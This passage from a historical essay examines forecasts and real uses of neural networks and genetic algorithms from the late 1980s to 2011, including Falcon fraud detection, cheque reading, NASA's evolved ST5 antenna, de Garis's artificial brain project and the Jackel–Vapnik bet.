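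NCR, a maker of banking equipment, built the system into its cheque readers, and several American banks had been using it since June 1996. The number of cheques it read is uncertain, because LeCun and colleagues write "millions of checks per month" in one place and millions per day in another. An earlier paper by Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, also gives a monthly figure, so the daily one may reflect later growth or may be a mistake.

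The cheque reader was software, and special neural hardware played little part in any of these uses. In 1995 the Office of Naval Research called the Ni1000, a chip from Intel and Nestor, the fastest neural network processor. It expected the chip to recognise 5,000 to 10,000 handwritten characters per second, against about 30 for an ordinary Intel processor. The article on the chip gives its speed as 25 billion connections per second in an editor's note and 16.5 billion operations per second in the main text. DARPA's panels had forecast systems that would process a trillion connections per second by 1993 or 1994. A system would have needed at least 40 of these chips to reach that speed.

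### Detecting card fraud

Detecting card fraud was the other large success. Chase Manhattan had a neural network for it by February 1990, when the newspaper American Banker described the software. Falcon, from the San Diego company HNC, was the product that spread through the industry. According to Fair Isaac's *HNC Software Webcast* (2002), HNC's founders became interested in neural networks in the mid-1980s at TRW, a defence contractor, raised about $500,000 to look for commercial uses, and "stumbled upon" card fraud in 1992. HNC (1993) dates Falcon's introduction to September 1992.

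Until then, card issuers had mostly relied on customers to report a stolen card, or on simple rules with one or two thresholds. HNC applied for a patent on its method in the month Falcon launched. The patent as granted, *Fraud detection using predictive modeling* (Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues, 1998), illustrates the trouble with simple rules. A loose rule might catch 20% of frauds but raise 200 false alarms for every real case, while a stricter one might raise only 20 but catch just 8% of frauds. A rule that tests each variable separately cannot detect a purchase that is suspicious only because of a combination of variables, such as jewellery bought late at night by a customer who never buys it at that hour.

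In the patent, the network's inputs describe a cardholder's behaviour over three periods: the current day, the past seven days and a longer history. They include the amounts spent, the kinds of shop, the times of purchases, the number of refused transactions and the fraud rate in the area. The main output is a score for the likelihood of fraud. The system also gives reason codes, which show the bank's staff which inputs contributed most to the score. Computerworld had reported in 1988 that neural networks could not explain their decisions, and reason codes partly answered this complaint.

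Fraud is rare, so a random sample of transactions would contain very few examples of it. HNC's engineers therefore took from two years of records every account with known fraud and about ten accounts without fraud for each one. From these they selected 25,000 "account-days", each covering one customer's activity on one day. They included a fraudulent day only if it was the first or second day of the fraud, presumably because a bank gains most by stopping a thief early. The version in the patent ran on an IBM 3090 mainframe.

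Falcon could check a purchase while the shop waited for approval, so the bank could refuse it before a thief left with the goods. According to HNC Software's *Form 10-K* (1999), the company's annual report for 1998, banks generally paid for Falcon by usage, under contracts of one to seven years. These customers were relying on the system, whereas many early buyers of neural network software had only been trying it out.

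Falcon gained customers quickly. American Banker's *Canada Trust Co. Signs Pact to Use HNC System for Fighting Card Fraud* gives an early count of 24 American issuers with more than 70 million accounts. HNC said that Falcon reduced fraud losses by 20% to 30% compared with other methods, a figure that customers could check against their own losses. By the time HNC released a version ready for the year 2000, American Banker's *Card Briefs* listed 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers and a majority of the top 50 in the United States as Falcon users. In 2001, CU Times' *Major Vendor Now Bids to Throw Neural Net Over Money Launderers* reported that HNC's products helped to screen 85% of all American credit card transactions.

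In both cheque reading and fraud detection, a large institution already held a huge number of examples with known answers, and each small improvement saved money on millions of transactions. Staff could also deal with the cases in which the network's output was uncertain. Few of the firms at the Oxford conference had all of these advantages.

### The $1 billion forecast

Stewart forecast growth of 63% a year, from $140 million in 1991 to $1 billion in 1995. The SIENA partners estimated actual growth at 20% to 30% a year. At 25%, $140 million in 1991 would grow to $342 million in 1995 and pass $1 billion in 2000. It would pass $1 billion in 1999 at 30% growth and in 2002 at 20%.

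The surveys provide a check on this path. The Commerce Department's $150 million for 1993 includes fuzzy logic, but vendors earned $26 million of their $32 million from neural networks. If the same share applied to in-house work, neural networks made up about $122 million of the total. Two years of growth at 25% would bring that to about $190 million in 1995. Adding SIENA's $140 million to $178 million for the European Union gives $330 million to $368 million, a range that includes the $342 million on the 25% path.

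The sum leaves out Japan and the rest of the world, so the true total was somewhat higher, but it cannot have been anywhere near $1 billion. Other countries would have had to spend more than $600 million on neural networks in 1995, and the Commerce Department had put the market for all AI outside North America at about $300 million in 1993. Even if all of the $150 million had been neural networks, and had grown by 30% a year, North America and the European Union together would have reached only about $430 million.

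Other analysts made similar mistakes. SIENA quotes a 1992 forecast by the research firm Frost and Sullivan of about 1 billion ECU worldwide in 1996, with growth of 45% a year. The European Union's actual market was 11% to 14% of that. At the growth rates in Market Intelligence Research's forecast, which Tech Monitor reported, neural networks and fuzzy logic together would have reached about $785 million worldwide in 1993, nearly as much as the Commerce Department's estimate for all AI. (Part of this gap may come from Japanese appliances with fuzzy logic, which the department may not have counted.)

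| Forecast for neural networks | Predicted year | Year reached at 25% growth | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart, $1 billion | 1995 | 2000 | +5 |
| Frost and Sullivan, about $1.27 billion | 1996 | 2001 | +5 |
| Market Intelligence Research, about $2.1 billion | 1998 | 2003 or 2004 | +5 or +6 |

The errors in the last column are estimates, because the surveys stop in the mid-1990s and the figures for later years extend the trend. For scale, Tech Monitor reported that HNC's revenue rose by 32% to $195 million in 2000, so growth of 25% in the wider market is not absurd. But $1 billion would have been about five times the revenue of HNC, one of the field's most successful companies, and much of what HNC sold was not neural networks. Its three leading products made up 49.2% of its revenue in 1998, and of these, one was for reviewing medical bills and another for managing shops' stock.

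The forecasts look much worse if the market is defined more narrowly. Stewart referred to sales of neural network products. If that means only what vendors sold, the North American figure for 1993 is $26 million, and Stewart's 1991 starting figure of $140 million was probably far too high. At 25% growth a year, North American vendors would not have reached $1 billion until 2010, 15 years later than forecast. The estimate of a five-year error is more generous because it includes the work that firms and governments did for themselves.

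The Commerce Department's own forecast, that neural networks might overtake expert systems within a decade, is harder to judge. The market for expert systems was nearly three times as large in 1993. Growing by 25% a year, neural networks would have caught up by 1998 if expert systems had stopped growing, and by 2002 if expert systems had grown by 10% a year. But by then the two were hard to separate. Falcon let banks add their own rules to the network's score, and HNC also sold a loan approval system that used expert rules.

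### Why the market forecasts were too high

In Kappen and colleagues' explanation, demand for a new technology comes in two overlapping waves. In the first, many organisations, most of them large, investigate the technology through studies and trial projects. New companies form to serve them, and some quickly disappear. The second wave, demand for applications that have proved their worth, grows more slowly but lasts. Between the waves, total sales may level off or fall, and weaker suppliers fail or merge.

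In this account, analysts err by assuming that growth during the first wave will continue. If twenty firms buy a trial system one year and a hundred do the next, the market appears to be growing fivefold. But a firm needs to investigate a technology only once. If ten of the hundred find a lasting use, later sales depend on those ten and the firms that copy them. Kappen and colleagues call the resulting forecasts "bizarre predictions of market size".

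Evidence from Britain gives some support for this. Around 5,000 companies registered with a three-year government programme to interest firms in neural networks, according to SIENA, and Tech Monitor reported that 1,000 firms were investigating possible uses. SIENA put the number of actual users, under its fairly strict definition, only at more than "several hundred". The 1991 market also fits, since most of it was development tools and custom applications, which firms buy to experiment.

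People who worked in the business offered this explanation after the event and did not test it against other technologies. It also does not account for the size of the second wave, which depended on how many problems had plentiful examples and tolerated occasional errors. Nobody could have learned that number from a sales chart in 1991. The explanation is still useful as advice to forecasters because it points to a figure they could have measured at the time, the share of sales from customers who had already used a system and were paying to keep it.

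Kappen and colleagues add a third stage, in which the technology becomes one standard technique among many and a separate market for it no longer means much. The Commerce Department had already noticed the start of this when it wrote that AI was losing its identity as a distinct product and disappearing into larger programs. For example, a bank that bought a cheque reader from NCR in 1996 was buying a neural network as part of another product. Analysts who added up sales of "neural networks" would have missed much of the technology's value, so the market figures become less reliable as the technology succeeds.

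### When neural networks reached first commercial and routine use

Neural networks were in commercial use by early 1988. Kappen and colleagues name Nestor as the first company to exploit them commercially, and its loan-risk program was one of four working systems that DARPA's panels had found by then. The first commercial use could be dated earlier if the one-unit telephone device counts as a network.

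Neural networks came into routine use in an industry around 1995, in OCR. Davis stated that year that most commercial OCR systems used them, and LeCun and colleagues wrote in 1998 that a large proportion of modern OCR systems used networks trained by backpropagation. Neither source gives a count, so the date could be wrong by a year or two. Card fraud detection followed in the late 1990s, when most of the largest American issuers used Falcon. Routine use thus came about seven years after the first commercial systems.

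The DARPA study's cautious, undated forecast that neural networks would find a niche did best, and it describes the 1990s well. Davis wrote in 1995 that neural networks had "not yet revolutionized" intelligent computing, and called the field an early adolescent.

Whether neural networks had reached mass use inside products is harder to judge than the sales figures suggest. By 2001 most Americans with a credit card relied on a neural network whenever they paid with it, though hardly any would have known. The network ran on the bank's computers, not in anything the customer owned. The evidence for other rich countries is thinner, though Falcon covered more than 400 million cards worldwide by 2002. A 1988 forecast that most American cardholders would be using neural networks by 2000 would have been about right, even though the industry selling them was still small.

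## Genetic algorithms from 1989 to 2011: forecasts and uses

Forecasts of how much money genetic algorithms would earn are hard to find, and perhaps no market analyst made one. The method's inventors and promoters did make forecasts, but mostly about what it would be able to do. They had some encouragement in the early 1990s. Akin (1994), in *evolutionary computation*, wrote that evolutionary algorithms had become widely accepted as practical methods over the previous five years. However, David Goldberg of the University of Illinois, who wrote a well-known 1989 textbook on the subject, recalled in *Genetic and Evolutionary Algorithms in the Real World* (1999) that only a small group of devoted specialists used the method at the time of his first lecture trip to Japan in 1992.

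### What Holland and Goldberg expected

In July 1992, John Holland explained genetic algorithms in Scientific American. He expected them to benefit from massively parallel computers, because each of the many processors can handle one string, and strings need to interact only in pairs, for crossover. His group had run classifier systems, which are evolving sets of if-then rules, with as many as 8,000 rules. Large animal species may number in the millions and insects in the trillions, and Holland thought that software populations closer to those sizes would search much more effectively because they would test more building blocks at once. He expected classifier systems to be capable of "remarkably complex behavior".

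Holland's forecast gave no date and depended on parallel computers becoming common. Parallel computers did become common, but classifier systems remained a minor technique. *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive ("HUMIE") Winners* (Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, 2014) lists the 42 winners from 2004 to 2013 of an annual competition for evolved results that match human work. Only one winner used genetics-based machine learning, the field that includes classifier systems.

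In *From Competence to Efficiency*, a talk from the mid-1990s, Goldberg described growing complaints that users of genetic algorithms spent too much time "diddling" with codes and settings and still could not be sure of success. He thought the complaints were justified. Theory and experiments in 1993 had shown that simple genetic algorithms could solve only fairly easy problems.

One cause is that crossover can separate bits that work well together. If two such bits are neighbours in a six-bit string, only one of the five possible cuts separates them, but if they are at opposite ends, every cut does. Engineers therefore need to put related variables close together in the string, but they often don't know which are related. Goldberg proposed what he called "competent" genetic algorithms, which adapt their operators to the problem, for example by learning which bits belong together. He expected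 their running time to grow no faster than the square of the number of variables.

Goldberg's talk divided the history of the field into eras, ending with a "Golden Age of Automated Innovation (20xx to ???)", which could begin in any year through 2099. The 1999 essay also gave no years, but it was more specific about what would happen. Goldberg predicted that competent genetic algorithms would become an ordinary part of corporate problem solving, just as engineers use the finite element method to calculate stresses and flows. Companies that mastered them quickly would gain an advantage. Researchers would develop "creative" algorithms that carried ideas from one field to another, and social scientists would use such programs as models of human innovation.

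In the same essay, Goldberg acknowledged that many of the algorithms in use did not scale up from toy problems to industrial ones, and that competent versions had not yet reached everyday practice. The competent versions seem to have spread slowly afterwards. Of the winners listed by Kannappan and colleagues, fifteen used genetic algorithms in the narrow sense. Four of these used a standard version, and only one appears to have used an algorithm of the type Goldberg recommended. Prizewinners don't represent companies in general, but they are the people most likely to have known about the newer methods.

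### Factory schedules, casks and turbines

Scheduling was a natural commercial use for genetic algorithms, because a program can easily score a schedule but has difficulty finding the best one. The best-known customer was the farm machinery company Deere, which made 90 models of seed planter in Moline, Illinois. Whenever a model took longer to assemble, the orders behind it piled up. The Wall Street Journal reported that engineers at Bolt Beranek & Newman, a defence contractor, had already used genetic algorithms to schedule work at a US Navy laboratory. They were planning to start a company, and Deere became their first commercial client. A former shop worker started the program on a PC before going home each day and left it to breed more than 600,000 schedules, and monthly output rose sharply.

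The journalist Sharon Begley's *Software au Naturel* gives the number of possible schedules as about 1.5 million. That can't be right if the 90 models could follow each other in any order, since even ten models have 3.6 million possible orders. With only 1.5 million schedules, the PC could have tried them all in three nights, and Deere would not have needed a genetic algorithm.

Deere's supplier appears to have been Optimax, which the software company i2 bought for $53 million in 1997, according to *Some published success*, a lecture slide on scheduling. The price of one company is a poor measure of the size of a market, but it is one of the few dollar figures on record for genetic algorithms. HNC's revenue in 2000 alone was more than three times as much.

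Discover described a similar success in planning the storage of casks. The plan had to change every week with the market, and five full-time employees had drawn it up, partly by intuition. With software based on genetic algorithms, one person could do the work, and the warehouse became nearly twice as efficient.

General Electric and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute carried out the turbine project in which a genetic algorithm improved on an expert system's designs. The program searched a space of more than 10<sup>387</sup> designs and scored each candidate on about 50 constraints, such as pressure and wall smoothness. At 30 seconds per simulation, one workstation could test at most 5,760 designs in the two days the work took. Such a small search was probably useful only because it began with good designs. Even a modest improvement was valuable, since developing an engine could cost up to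 $2 billion.

Unlike the banks that trained neural networks, Deere and General Electric needed only a way to score proposed solutions, and their engineers could check the result before using it. Many companies had similar problems, but each problem needed its own encoding and scoring program, so suppliers could not easily sell them all the same product.

### Koza's evolved inventions

Genetic programming evolves programs instead of fixed strings. John Koza of Stanford University, its best-known advocate, argued in a 1992 book that virtually all problems in AI amount to a search for a program, and that genetic programming could carry out the search. About a decade later, the abstract of Koza's talk *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming* reported 36 results that matched human work and described such results as routine. *Human-competitive results produced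 by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) reported at least 76.

Many of these results were electrical circuits. Here the evolving program is a set of instructions for building a circuit, and a simulator scores the circuit it produces. Even the best circuit in the first, random generation usually has only one or a few working parts, because random parts rarely fit together. Later generations add more working parts. One run produced a filter that George Campbell had patented in 1917.

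Koza calls a result human-competitive if it meets at least one of eight criteria:

- It matches a past patented invention, improves on a patented one, or could itself receive a patent.
- It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new.
- It equals or beats an entry in an archive that recognised experts maintain.
- It is publishable as a new scientific result, regardless of how it came about.
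- It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made steady progress.
- It equals or beats something that counted as an achievement when people first discovered it.
- It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
- It holds its own in a regulated contest against people or programs that people wrote.

These criteria are broad. A filter that engineers had known for almost 80 years qualifies, and Koza's list includes a football-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written ones. The criteria also don't require that anyone used the result, or limit how much human work went into setting up the run.

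Koza and others had much more impressive results, evolving circuits that did the job of six inventions patented in 2000 and 2001, and lens systems that did the job of six patented between 1940 and 2000. In each group, one design infringed the existing patent and the other five worked differently enough to avoid infringement. Koza's group also received a patent in 2005 for evolved controllers and tuning rules that outperformed the standard rules.

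Koza expected more because the group's results had improved with its computers. The table shows the machines it used from 1987 to 2002.

| Machine | Period | Computing power (first machine = 1) | Human-competitive results | Most advanced results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 | toy problems |
| 64-node Transtech | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 | results unrelated to patents |
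| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 | 20th-century patented inventions |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 | circuits including their physical layout |
| 1,000-node Pentium II | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 | 21st-century patented inventions and two new ones |

Koza assumed that available computing power would keep doubling about every 18 months. He calculated that an 80-hour run would then take 48 minutes in 2020 and 48 seconds in 2030. (The last figure should be about 29 seconds, because he divided the time by 100 for each decade.) He concluded that genetic programming would produce a growing number of human-competitive results, and more complex ones.

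The table supports this only in part. The kinds of result became more advanced, but the Pentium machine was 68 times as powerful as the Parsytec and produced the same number of results, though in less time. The group was also gaining experience and choosing harder problems, so greater computing power doesn't fully explain the progress. Each step up took roughly ten times as much computing. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a tenfold increase takes about five years, so Koza could expect two such steps per decade. The group had moved faster than that in the 1990s partly by buying machines with more processors.

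The number of results grew far more slowly than computing power. Koza's first 36 results took nine years, until about 2003, or four a year. The next 40 took about seven years, or nearly six a year. Computing power would have grown about 25-fold over those seven years at the rate Koza assumed. The competition for human-competitive work, which awards cash prizes, had six winners in 2004, eight in 2005 and three or four a year from 2006 to 2013. The drop does not show that the field was declining, since the number of winners also depends on how many prizes the judges give.

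### How NASA evolved an antenna

One of the 2004 prizes went to an antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a NASA mission to test new technology on three small satellites. Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe the whole design process in detail. Each satellite was about half a metre across and carried two antennas, one on top and one underneath.

NASA at first required the antenna to have a gain of at least 0 decibels at angles between 40° and 80° from straight up. Gain is the strength of an antenna's signal in a particular direction, relative to an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The standing wave ratio, which measures how much of the signal bounces back where the cable meets the antenna, had to stay below 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving. A ratio of 1 means that none of the signal bounces back. The whole antenna had to fit into a cylinder about 15 centimetres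 high and wide.

The program encoded each candidate as a tree of building instructions. One instruction added a straight piece of wire of a given length, and three others rotated the direction of the next piece, each around a different axis. Starting with a vertical wire 0.4 centimetres long, the program followed the instructions to build one arm, then made three copies of it at right angles to one another. A simulator calculated how the antenna would perform.

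The fitness score was the product of three numbers, and lower scores were better. The first number was based on the standing wave ratios, the second on the shortfall in gain, and the third on the number of directions in which gain was below the minimum. The ratio stopped affecting the score once it fell to 1.1, so selection did not favor designs that lowered it further at the expense of gain.

Lohn, Linden and colleagues presented a prototype antenna in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2003). While the team was testing the first antennas for flight, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also had to work between 0° and 40°, with a gain of at least −5 decibels. The four-armed design could not do this because its symmetry left a blind spot directly overhead, so the engineers switched to a single arm. They also ruled out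 branches, which had been hard to make precisely enough. Because the satellites would be spinning, they replaced the count of weak directions with a measure of how even the signal was all the way round.

They also changed the gain score so that each angle could have its own target and weight. At 60°, for example, the target was 2 decibels and the lower limit was 0. The penalty for a gain of 1 decibel was 1, its distance from the target. The penalty for a gain of −1 decibel was 5, which is the 2 decibels from the target to the limit plus three times the 1 decibel below the limit. The program then multiplied each penalty by a weight. At the receiving frequency, the weight was 1 at 60° but 0.1 at 20°, so the same penalty counted ten times as much at 60°.

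Linden and colleagues describe evolutionary design as a search through millions of candidates, but don't say exactly how many were tested for the antenna that flew. NASA told SpaceNews that the initial design took about ten hours of computing. Testing a million candidates in that time would require simulating about 28 per second.

The result was a single wire with odd bends that an engineer would have been unlikely to draw. The team changed the software and evolved the new design in less than a month. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006, carrying what Linden and colleagues describe as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

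NASA had also hired a contractor to design an antenna by conventional methods. On a model of the satellite, two of the contractor's antennas achieved 38% efficiency, two evolved antennas achieved 93%, and one of each achieved 80%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, and the conventional one took about five. These comparisons come from the team that evolved the antenna and involve only one rival design, so another contractor might have done better. The program also found its good design only among those the engineers had made possible, since they had made several important decisions themselves, such as using a single wire and choosing what the fitness score included.

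### De Garis's billion neurons

In *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996), Hugo de Garis, a researcher at the ATR laboratories in Kyoto, set out to evolve an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001, the end of an eight-year project. He argued that people could not design anything so complicated, but that evolution could produce it. As long as the fitness score kept rising, it would not matter how complex the network became or whether anyone understood it. He expected this idea to be the basis of most 21st-century technologies.

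The networks were to grow inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that repeatedly update their states according to those of their neighbours. De Garis wrote rules that made trails of cells grow through the grid, and a genetic algorithm evolved the sequence of instructions the trails followed, such as "extend", "turn left" and "split". Trails that collided could form connections. The finished trails carried signals that weakened with distance, so a trail's length served as its weight.

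De Garis based the date on hardware. A workstation could already have a gigabyte of memory, enough to store the states of a billion cells. The best machine available, from MIT, updated 200 million cells per second, but de Garis hoped that one from the Japanese telephone company NTT would soon update 100 billion per second. Growing and testing one small network, or module, in a cube of a million cells might take 500 updates of the whole cube. NTT's machine would do this in 5 milliseconds, so it could evolve 100 candidates for 100 generations in less than a minute. The MIT machine would need about seven hours for the same run. But de Garis thought that reaching a billion neurons by 2001 would probably require a further machine with nanoscale electronics.

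De Garis at first became more confident. On a web page that Leitl reposted in January 1997, he reported that the group had put together about 10 million neurons and wrote that "the numbers are no longer the issue". But in 1999 the Krasnow Institute announced a talk that described a billion neurons as the project's "original aim". The new plan was to control a robot kitten with at most 40 million neurons in 32,000 modules.

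The hardware did become fast enough to evolve modules quickly. In *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara describe a machine designed to update 150 billion cells per second and evolve a module of about 1,000 neurons in about a second. *Genobyte's brain thinks for itself* reports that a machine of this type in Colorado entered the 2001 Guinness book as the world's most complex artificial brain, with 74.5 million neurons. That was 7% of the target. The machine had a simulated kitten that could walk, but the neuron count does not show what else the neurons could do.

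In *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, Broderick (2002) reposted de Garis's account of what went wrong with a machine that Starlab, a research company in Brussels, had bought for half a million dollars. The machine often cut off the building's power, and its designer switched it off over the internet after Starlab failed to pay in full. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001. De Garis had seen the machine running for only about a month. He blamed the failure on the people involved, but still believed that someone would eventually build an artificial brain. He also predicted that quantum computers would largely replace evolutionary search.

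Besides money and wiring, design work was probably an obstacle. People had to specify what each module should do and how the modules should connect. If that took one hour per module, 32,000 modules would take one person about 16 working years, and the million modules needed for a billion neurons would take 500 working years. Faster hardware would not have shortened this work. De Garis's argument that complexity doesn't matter holds only when there is a score that rises steadily as behaviour gets closer to what is wanted, and nobody had such a score for a whole brain. No one had evolved a billion-neuron brain by the end of 2011, so the forecast was already more than ten years too early.

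### How far genetic algorithms had spread by 2011

Genetic algorithms had clearly met only the first of the five measures of widespread use.

| Measure | Position at the end of 2011 |
|---|---|
| First commercial use | reached by the mid-1990s, with Deere |
| Routine use in an industry | possible in factory scheduling, but without counts of users to confirm it |
| Mass use inside products | not reached |
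| Mass knowing use | not reached |
| Majority of computation | not reached |

The evidence for routine use is mostly anecdotal. *Some published success* calls manufacturing scheduling a major area of application, and Goldberg wrote in 1999 that genetic algorithms were becoming everyday business tools, which suggests that routine use began around 2000. Neither source gives the share of factories or planning programs that used them.

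Mass use inside products is an awkward measure for genetic algorithms because they are usually run before the product exists. The ST5 antenna, for example, is a bent wire that contains no program. An airline passenger might have benefited from a genetic algorithm used to design the engine, and a farmer might have received a Deere planter sooner because of one. In contrast, a neural network for fraud detection has to run every time someone pays with a card. Genetic algorithms could therefore affect many more people than the table shows, but their influence would be hard to measure.

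### Success or disappointment

Supporters could point to successes in many fields. TalkOrigins, a website that defends evolution against creationists, calls genetic algorithms "enormously powerful and successful", and they are a useful example for its case. Kannappan and colleagues found prize-winning results in 21 areas, from antennas and lenses to games and medicine. Twenty of the 42 winners solved design problems, where a new and unexpected answer is most valuable. Two of the team had won eight of the prizes between them, so the team was hardly neutral, but its list does show that the method worked on many kinds of problems.

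The prize record is weaker evidence of adoption. Of the 42 winners, 33 came from universities alone, six from government laboratories and only three from industry or collaborations with industry. These figures probably understate industrial use, because universities publish more than companies do and a factory has little reason to enter its production schedule for a prize. Even so, they fit a specialist tool better than the ordinary part of corporate life that Goldberg had predicted.

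Genetic algorithms were a disappointment as a path to general machine learning. Koza had proposed to solve virtually all problems in AI by evolving programs, but only four of the 42 winners involved programming. Two of the four repaired faults in software that people had written, and one of these repairs drew on the parts of the code that already worked. Goldberg's improved algorithms did not remove the problem of scale either. If the computation required grows with the square of the number of variables, evolving a neural network with a million weights takes 100 million times as much computation as evolving a turbine design with 100 variables.

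Some of the excitement may have come from the name. *Evolutionary computation*, an online notebook, praises Holland's book highly but says that nobody would have "babbled" about the method had he called it "stochastic combinatory optimization". That name would have raised few hopes of artificial brains, and the method's record in scheduling and design would have looked respectable.

By 2014 some leading researchers had changed their aims. Koza had wanted genetic programming to produce a lot of artificial intelligence from very little human input. Kannappan and colleagues found that many winners had instead built expert knowledge into their programs, and they recommended using as much of it as possible. They thought it was enough for evolution to add a useful improvement, such as fitting 1% or 2% more transistors onto a chip.

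## Predictions that neural networks would fade, 1995 to 2011

While market analysts were predicting too much growth for neural networks, some researchers wrongly expected better methods to replace the networks within a few years. For about fifteen years, the research literature seemed to support this prediction.

### The bet between Jackel and Vapnik

In 1995 Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik, researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs, made two written bets, each for a dinner. Jackel headed the group that worked on reading cheques, and Vapnik was the leading advocate of the support vector machine, a rival to neural networks. Yann LeCun, who worked in Jackel's group, signed as witness.

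In the first bet, Jackel wagered that by 2000 people would understand why large neural networks trained on large data sets worked as well as they did. This meant having clear mathematical conditions and bounds, such as a limit on how many errors a network of a given size would make after a given number of examples. Vapnik bet that they would not, and added that he would still win if he worked out the theory himself.

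In the second bet, Vapnik predicted that by 2005 no sane person would be using neural networks essentially like those of 1995, and Jackel bet that people would.

Each man lost the bet he had proposed. Nobody had the theory by 2000, and important parts of it were still missing in 2022, so Jackel's forecast was at least 22 years too early. In a 2022 entry in his online notebook, *Neural Nets, Connectionism, Perceptrons, etc* (2001), the statistician Cosma Shalizi listed things about neural networks that researchers did not yet understand. One was why a network can do well on new examples even when it is large enough to memorise random data.

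Vapnik lost the second bet because plenty of people were still using such networks in 2005. The phrase "essentially like those of 1995" doesn't change that result. In 2003, *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, recommended a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, with fewer refinements than LeCun's networks of the 1990s. The phrase would have mattered much more with a deadline of 2025, because Vapnik could have argued that modern networks are so much larger, and so different in layout, that hardly anyone still used the 1995 kind. But he would have won only on a technicality, since the networks that replaced the 1995 kind were also neural networks.

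People kept using neural networks without a theory that explained why they worked, which neither Jackel nor Vapnik seems to have expected. Jackel thought that since the networks worked, someone would explain why, and Vapnik thought people would abandon a method that nobody could explain.

### What replaced neural networks in research

A support vector machine sorts examples into two classes. It treats each example as a point and finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, so that new points that differ slightly from the old ones still fall on the correct side.

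Often no flat boundary can separate the classes. Exclusive-or is again the simplest case, because no straight line separates 01 and 10 from 00 and 11. A support vector machine handles such cases by adding features computed by a fixed formula. If the product of the two inputs becomes a third feature, then the first input plus the second minus twice the product equals 1 for 01 and 10, and 0 for 00 and 11. A boundary at ½ now separates them. The hidden unit with a weight of −2 served the same purpose in Rumelhart and colleagues' network, but that network had to learn its feature, while a support vector machine's features are fixed from the start. A shortcut called the kernel trick lets the machine use enormous numbers of such features without computing each one.

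According to *Intelligence is not Artificial*, a history on a personal website, Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis invented the original method in 1963, and Isabelle Guyon at Bell Labs extended it to curved boundaries in the early 1990s. The two camps were closer than the bet suggests. *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, a summary by LeCun, Bengio, Vapnik and colleagues, put both methods in the same family because both learn by following the slope of an error.

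But support vector machines were easier to use. Given the same data and settings, two researchers will get the same result, because training a support vector machine has a single best solution. A neural network's result depends on its random starting weights and on many choices by its designer. *A Personal Revisitation of Neural Nets*, a Cambridge technical report from 2002, called the design of a network "an art rather than a science". Simard and colleagues thought research had slowed because people believed training required "arcane black magic".

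The other main rival was the ensemble of decision trees. A decision tree classifies an example through a series of tests, such as whether a purchase is over $500 and then whether the shop is abroad. An ensemble combines many different trees and takes the majority answer. If three trees are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. Real trees tend to make some of the same errors, so ensemble methods vary the data used to train each tree. In *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, Tom Mitchell (2026) describes ensembles as very successful and commercially very important.

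MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, allows a direct comparison between neural networks and support vector machines. Simard and colleagues compiled these results from their own experiments and earlier work. Most of the methods were also trained on distorted copies of the images. Simple distortions shift, rotate or slant a digit, and elastic ones bend it the way an unsteady hand would.

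| Method | Distorted copies | Error rate | Digits misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary two-layer network | none | 1.6% | 160 |
| Support vector machine | simple | 1.4% | 140 |
| LeNet-5 | simple | 0.8% | 80 |
| Ordinary two-layer network | elastic | 0.7% | 70 |
| Improved ("virtual") support vector machine | simple | 0.6% | 60 |
| New convolutional network | simple | 0.6% | 60 |
| New convolutional network | elastic | 0.4% | 40 |

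The improved support vector machine beat LeNet-5, the network at the centre of AT&T's cheque reader, on the kind of task LeCun had designed it for. Simard and colleagues then retook the lead for neural networks, but by only 20 digits in 10,000, and with extra training images the support vector machine had not had. A researcher choosing a method in 2002 had good reason to pick the support vector machine. On problems other than images, the case for neural networks' rivals was often stronger. Hinton, one of the strongest believers in neural networks, admits in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning* that in the 1990s other methods "did as well or better than neural nets on many problems" and were easier for a novice.

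Neural networks soon fell further out of favour than the results justified. In 2000 the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), one of the field's main conferences, pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Those with "support vector machine" in the title were more likely to be accepted. Shalizi recalls neural networks "virtually disappearing" from the proceedings. He felt old-fashioned when he included them in a data mining course in 2008, and dropped them the next year. According to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, LeCun told an interviewer that other researchers mocked neural networks and sometimes saw people like him as "marginal crazy people".

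### What puzzled the statisticians

Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician and a pioneer of tree ensembles, had reviewed papers for NIPS. In 1995 he published a list of questions that he thought the field should be answering. He asked why networks with huge numbers of weights don't overfit, how many of those weights really count, why backpropagation doesn't end up in a poor local minimum, and when training should stop.

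Overfitting means learning the accidents of the examples instead of the pattern behind them. Suppose 20 measurements lie roughly along a smooth curve. A polynomial with 20 adjustable numbers can pass through every one, but it may swing wildly in between, making its predictions for new points useless. In a small curve-fitting experiment, networks with 151 weights, about seven times the number of data points, still learned a reasonably smooth curve, although by this reasoning they should have done even worse than the polynomial. Backpropagation seemed to favour smooth solutions even though nothing in the method explicitly required them.

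Breiman's question about local minima was an old one. Rumelhart and colleagues had reported in 1985 that local minima did little harm, and later users mostly agreed, based on experience rather than proof. Breiman remarked that hardly anyone in the field seemed to worry about the question.

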